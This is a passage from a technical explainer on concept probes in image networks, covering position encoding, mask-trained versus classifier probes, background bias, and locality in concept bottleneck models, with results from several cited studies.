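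Islam and colleagues also conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, while object identity mostly doesn't. The table supports this less clearly, because there are always ten kinds of object but the number of cells rises from 9 to 49. On the 3×3 grid, where the two tasks have about the same number of possible answers, PermuteNet named the cell correctly slightly more often than the object. Shuffling the channels doesn't change their sum, so a network could learn to encode its answer in that sum, which is easier with ten possible answers than with 49.

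GAPNet was also trained to encode position, which ordinary training doesn't do directly. In a supplementary experiment more relevant to concept probes, Islam and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and trained only a 1×1 convolution followed by averaging. Both steps are linear, so their order doesn't matter, and together they form a pooled probe with one output per cell. The probe could recover the picture's position from this network and from one trained to label the pixels of photographs.

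A probe with the same weights at every position can still learn "striped on the left" if some channels respond mainly to stripes on the left. It can also learn a position by accident. If the wheel is at the bottom of every training image for "wheel", a pooled probe may give weight to channels that respond to the bottom of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect something like this in their own pooled probes, some of which still relied on the upper corners of the image.

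Some networks also use these channels. Islam and colleagues studied a network that labels street scenes and ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed when the image was flipped from left to right. Switching off the 500 highest-ranked channels reduced the network's mean IoU from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels reduced it to 70.5%. Flipping an image also reverses the shapes in it, so the researchers repeated the ranking with flipped kernels to separate the effect of shape from that of position, and got similar results.

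How much a network depends on position also varies with its training. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise small objects at one position and tested them on the same objects everywhere else. ResNet-50 did badly without earlier training, despite its average pooling, while VGG16 with an added pooling layer reached 98%. They couldn't explain the difference, though the pattern of errors suggested that the strides were responsible. Earlier training on ImageNet improved every network they tested, probably because random cropping had exposed them to objects in many positions.

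Later training can undo some of this invariance. One group of networks learned to recognise 3D objects anywhere in the image with at least 95% accuracy. After further training with the objects in a single position, their accuracy over the whole image fell to about 80%. A network fine-tuned on centred skin lesions could lose some invariance in the same way, so a concept direction that worked everywhere in the original network may need testing again.

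## Do segmentation masks give a direction closer to the concept?

Most photographs of horses also show grass, so a probe trained on image-level labels can score well on "horse" by detecting pasture. A mask marks which part of the picture is the horse, so training on masks should reduce the probe's reliance on the pasture. In experiments it does, but only modestly, and a mask-trained probe can still depend on the background.

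*Concept alignment* is the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept rather than features that merely occur with it. If a layer has no linearly readable information about horses, the researcher will notice because the probe's accuracy will be poor. It is harder to notice that a probe detects pasture instead of horses, because its accuracy may still be excellent.

### Probes trained without the concept

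To find out how much a high accuracy proves, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without a single example of the concept. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image area. For "horse", the procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary whole-map probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
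2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

Averaged over all concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-positive probes 74%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spuriously correlated features, which help predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

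The 74% is convincing evidence that accuracy alone can't show what a probe detects. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first probe. If the first vector measured only how horse-like an animal looks, its false positives would be cows and donkeys that look a bit like horses, and the second probe would learn to separate them from less horse-like images. The second probe would then find much the same direction and do well on real horses, even though neither probe used the background. The actual false positives seem to include mistakes due to background and mistakes due to resemblance. For "car" they were associated with roads and buildings, while for "dog" the important features were probably those of other living animals.

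Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair the ordinary vector v by subtracting the part it shares with the false-positive vector u, where both have length 1:

v − (u·v)u

They then generated images that strongly activate the repaired vector for "car", and these showed much less road and vegetation. But if some of the shared part describes the car itself, this subtraction removes that too.

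### Fitting a vector to masks

The researchers then trained probes on masks, using the same basic idea as Net2Vec. They shrank each mask to the size of the activation map and calculated how much each location contributes to the probe's score:

φ(h,w) = Σ_c v(c,h,w) · z(c,h,w)

The sigmoid function turns this contribution into a probability, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the mask. The training set also included images without the concept, whose masks were empty.

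The loss for each location depends only on the weights at that location, so if each location has its own weights, this method trains a separate small probe for each one, on just 100 examples. Sharing weights across locations means training one such probe on the examples from all locations.

To decide whether an image contains a horse, the researchers added up the contributions and compared the sum with a threshold halfway between the average scores of the two groups of training images. They also tried two ways of combining masks with image-level labels. The *mixed* vector is the average of the classifier's vector and the mask-trained one. The *joint* vector comes from minimising a weighted sum of both losses, with a weight of 0.99 on the classifier's loss and 0.01 on the mask loss.

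### Hard accuracy and the segmentation score

A horse probe that actually detects pasture can still have high ordinary accuracy if the horses in the test images also stand on pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore measured *hard accuracy*, the accuracy after replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that don't contain the concept.

Their *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence that comes from inside the mask. They divide the constant b evenly among the locations:

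φ*(h,w) = b/(H·W) + φ(h,w)

They then set negative values to zero and compare the total inside the mask m with the total for the whole map:

segmentation score = Σ m · max(0, φ*) / Σ max(0, φ*)

The 2×2 map used earlier to explain tied weights had contributions of −1, 6, 2 and −2. Dividing b = −4 equally among the four locations changes these to −2, 5, 1 and −3. If the wheel covers only the top right location, where the value is 5, the segmentation score is 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83.

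A map with the same positive value everywhere would get a score equal to the fraction of the image that the concept covers. The score is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same concepts than as an absolute measure.

### What masks and tied weights change

The researchers repeated the training five times, with these average results:

| Vector | Accuracy: separate weights | Accuracy: tied weights | Hard accuracy: separate | Hard accuracy: tied | Segmentation score: separate | Segmentation score: tied |
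|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.848 | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| Mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.590 | 0.607 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.586 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

The mask-trained vectors had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images and the highest on images with random backgrounds (hard accuracy). They also had the highest segmentation scores, but that is expected because they were trained to match masks, so hard accuracy is the more independent test.

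The best hard accuracy in the table is only 11 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. The mask-trained vectors beat the classifier by about four points. The test itself may partly explain why all the probes did badly. Pasting a horse onto a new background leaves sharp edges and mismatched lighting, which were rare in the network's training images, so its representation of the horse may change too. The threshold also comes from ordinary images. If pasting lowered every score by the same large amount, the probe would label every image "absent" and its accuracy would be 50%, even if horses still scored higher than everything else.

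The mask-trained vectors' poor accuracy on ordinary images may also come from a fairly harmless mismatch between training and testing. Training rewarded correct answers at single locations, but the test sums the contributions from all locations, so a large horse raises the total more than a small one, and small errors in the background accumulate. Taking the highest contribution instead of the sum might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

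Tying the weights improved both kinds of accuracy for every method. The mask-trained vectors gained the most on ordinary images, probably because they could now learn from all locations at once. In the table, the segmentation score also rose for four of the five methods, although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that tied weights improve it consistently. The mask-trained vectors' score fell from 0.231 to 0.225, about as much as scores vary between runs.

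The mixed vector with tied weights looks like the best compromise, since it matches the plain classifier's accuracy and beats it on the other two measures. The joint vector did worse than the classifier on all three measures, even though its training included masks. The researchers found the joint vector difficult to optimise reliably.

They also tested how well each vector withstands changes that shouldn't affect the concept, such as flipping the image, removing its colour or replacing its background. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, robustness is the average of

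1 − |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The mask-trained vectors with tied weights scored highest, with at least 0.991 on every test. But in a space of 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change and would score about 0.997, so a high score is not evidence that a vector captures its concept.

More training images helped the classifier and the mask-trained vectors, but the difference of means hardly improved. If 99 out of 100 horses stand on grass, a single horse on a beach barely moves the average, but a classifier can move its boundary to classify that horse correctly.

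The choice of method may matter less for TCAV. For the concept "dog", all the methods gave TCAV scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. With tied weights, the scores were almost the same whichever method produced the vector. But this is only one concept, and in several late layers the scores for dog breeds didn't stand out.

### Shiny metal and upper corners

To see what the vectors respond to, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked at the images whose activations were most similar to each one. For "car", the images closest to the classifier's vector tended to be street scenes with roads, buildings and vegetation, while those closest to the mask-trained vector tended to show shiny car parts. Maps of the contributions showed that the classifier relied on the lower part of the car, including the wheels and the road next to them, whereas the mask-trained vector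 responded more evenly across the car.

The mask loss explains this preference because it weights every location on the car equally, and far more locations show painted metal than wheels. A probe that detected only wheels would leave most of the car unmarked. Training on masks therefore favours textures that cover an object over the parts that distinguish it from other objects. Shiny metal helps a probe trace the outline of a car, but it also appears on buses and kettles.

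Unlike the other visualisations, the maps also showed that the vectors for some concepts, including "building", often relied on a feature in the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that this feature helps to detect sky, and so whether the picture was taken outdoors. But a simple sky detector should respond to the whole sky, and this feature appeared only in one spot. They suggest that padding at the edge of the image lets the network encode the position. Classifiers with tied weights still had this problem, but they relied on the corners much less.

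### Background bias in mask-trained probes

Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether probes trained on masks depend on the background. They trained location probes on seven networks for 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, two image collections with masks. They then cut the objects out of the test images and pasted them onto photographs of other scenes. To avoid backgrounds that already contained the concept, they excluded any photograph for which the concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions.

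For each type of scene, they compared the probes' IoU with the average over all the pasted backgrounds. The table gives the relative difference in percent, averaged over the seven networks. "Machinery" means engine rooms, and the last column is for the original photographs:

| Concept | Field | Road | Indoors | Machinery | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9 | +2.1 | +8.4 | −0.3 | +10.6 |
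| Cow | +8.8 | +0.2 | −19.1 | −17.9 | +14.7 |
| Horse | +8.0 | −0.1 | −12.5 | −15.1 | +7.9 |
| Red fox | +3.5 | −0.9 | −10.0 | −15.4 | +8.1 |
| Car | +10.9 | −6.8 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.2 |
| Train | +14.8 | −4.9 | −22.8 | −32.5 | +12.2 |

Some of these differences suggest that the probes use the background as evidence. For example, the probes outlined cats better indoors but cows much worse. But engine rooms lowered the IoU for nearly every concept, probably because they are full of detail that a probe can mistake for part of an object. Potted plants had their lowest IoU in botanical gardens, where the probe may have marked real plants in the background, which counted as errors.

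Schwalbe and colleagues warn that the probes detect wild animals less well on roads, which would matter for automated driving, but the effect in their results is small. Performance fell by 0.9% for red foxes and 2.2% for African elephants, and rose by 0.7% for wild boars. It fell more for cars, trains and street signs, which we would expect to find on roads. The researchers don't think that unlabelled cars and signs in the pasted backgrounds fully explain this. The probes may treat some of the road as part of the car, which would lower the IoU whenever the background contains a road.

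To reduce the bias, they trained new probes on objects with random backgrounds. These probes did better on pasted backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. The probes for cows, dogs and dining tables improved the most, so the old training images had probably caused much of the bias for these concepts. A weakness that remains after this training may come from the network itself, although a cluttered background would also be hard for an unbiased probe.

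This remedy needed only one pasted version of each training image, as using up to 32 didn't improve the IoU. Filling the background with a patchwork of different scenes worked about as well as using a single scene. All these methods still need masks to cut out the objects.

### Why a location on the horse contains the pasture

A mask specifies where the probe should respond, but doesn't limit which pixels can affect its response. After the third convolution in the three-block example network, the activation at a location on a horse's leg can depend on grass up to 7 pixels outside the image patch that location covers. In late layers of ResNet-50, the grass can be much further away.

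Suppose one channel responds to brown hair or paint at a location, and a second responds when there is grass around the location but not in its centre. A probe with v = (1, 1) and b = −1.5 gives these scores:

| Location | Brown surface | Grass around it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on a pasture | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pasture away from the horse | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Brown wall in a town | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
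| Horse on a road | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

If all the horses in the training images stand on pastures, this probe matches every mask perfectly. It doesn't mark the grass, but it relies on the grass to distinguish a horse from a wall, so it misses the horse on the road. Random backgrounds help because they make the second channel a poor predictor of where the horses are.

This dependence should be strongest for small objects and near the edges of large ones. In a layer with a small receptive field, a location in the middle of a large horse can't depend on the grass.

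### Locating a concept without masks

A whole-map or pooled probe needs no masks for training, and we can still check which parts of an image it relies on. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to do this. The simplest slides a black square across the image and records how the concept score changes at each position. The square was 30 pixels wide and moved 10 pixels at a time, which takes about 400 runs of the network for an image 224 pixels wide.

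The other two methods use gradients. They keep only the activations with the largest weights in the concept vector, calculate how strongly each pixel affects them, and repeat this 15 times with random noise added to the image. One method averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance.

Lucieri and colleagues tested the maps on artificial pictures inspired by skin lesions, whose class depends on the combination of small shapes inside a larger one. They marked the 2% of pixels with the highest values in each map. With the black squares, these pixels covered on average 68% of the concept's true area, compared with 38% and 36% for the gradient methods. The best average IoU was only 26%, but marking a fixed share of every image limits the IoU when the shapes differ in size.

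The network with the best maps, SE-ResNeXt-50, had the least accurate concept probes, at 73% on average. VGG16's probes were 86% accurate, but its maps were worse. This is another sign that a probe's accuracy is a poor indicator of which parts of the image it relies on.

The maps were also useful on photographs of faces, for which the researchers had no masks. They probed a network trained to classify people as male or female. The probe for "sideburns" was more than 80% accurate, but its map showed beards in general and never picked out sideburns. The network had probably learned to detect facial hair without distinguishing styles, since its task didn't require it to tell them apart.

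Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a simpler map, made by enlarging the contributions φ* to the size of the image. It needs one run of the network and no gradients, and the contributions add up exactly to the probe's score. But it places each contribution on the location's footprint, even if the pixels responsible are elsewhere in the receptive field. If a location on the horse scores highly because of the surrounding grass, the map will highlight the horse. Covering the grass with a black square would reveal the mistake, though the covered image is also an unusual input for the network.

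### Distant evidence in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict named concepts and then compute its final answer from those predictions. Its concept predictors usually learn from image-level labels, so they can pick up the same misleading cues as a probe.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out parts of birds in CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the model's prediction for that concept by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering an unrelated part changed it by almost as much, 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered, presumably from the body or head. The gap was larger for everyday objects in COCO, another image collection (0.144 against 0.095).

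The labels may explain some of the difference between the two collections. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual version of CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. These labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model can therefore get "tail colour" right by recognising the species, even when the tail isn't visible.

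Raman and colleagues also made artificial images with triangles and squares in fixed places, where the shape in one place gives no information about the others. All their networks predicted the shapes perfectly. Yet the researchers could change the prediction for a shape by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers, by searching for the most damaging changes to pixels outside that shape's area. The effect remained in the deepest networks when they kept the receptive field the same size, so they attribute it to depth. This doesn't rule out a role for the receptive field, which can still reach the neighbouring shapes when its size is fixed.

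Saralajew and colleagues found a large effect when they did shrink it. They compared a ResNet-50 with BagNets, which limit each location to a small patch of the image. After training the models to predict the bird concepts, they tested how well a linear probe could name the species from the concept scores alone:

| Network | Accuracy on the concepts | Accuracy on the species |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
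| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The best classifier using the annotators' own labels for each photograph identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. ResNet-50's concept scores therefore contain much more information about the species than the labelled concepts seem to provide. Most of this extra information is missing when a network is limited to 33-pixel patches, which suggests that it comes from a wider area of the image, though the networks also differ in other ways.

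Even with small patches, the scores could rely on the wrong part of the bird. With 33-pixel patches and the usual species labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. The highest response was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A small receptive field limits how far away the evidence can be, but the labels influence which patch the model uses.

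### Training with a few masks

Because masks are expensive, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tested how many a concept bottleneck model needs. Their model applies a 1×1 convolution to the patch vectors of a vision transformer, which gives one map per concept, and then averages each map into a concept score. Training rewards the model for matching the maps to labelled regions. (*SL-CBM* also makes its concept maps with a 1×1 convolution.)

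Yan and colleagues counted a map as correct if a window 90 pixels wide around its highest point touched the right region, a fairly generous test. Without any training on regions, the share of correct maps fell by 35 to 81 percentage points across six datasets, while accuracy on the concepts and classes changed little. Providing regions for 5% of the training images recovered 29 to 65 of those points. The maps remained nearly as good when they kept the whole transformer fixed, the case closest to an ordinary probe.

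A transformer's patch vectors can also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a correct map doesn't prove that the score depends on the labelled region. Yan and colleagues therefore altered copies of the same training image, disturbing the labelled region in some and a different region in others, and trained the model to lower the concept score more when the labelled region was disturbed. In a separate test, removing the correct region lowered the score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Without this training, the drop was 0.10 to 0.84, even though the maps were almost equally accurate.
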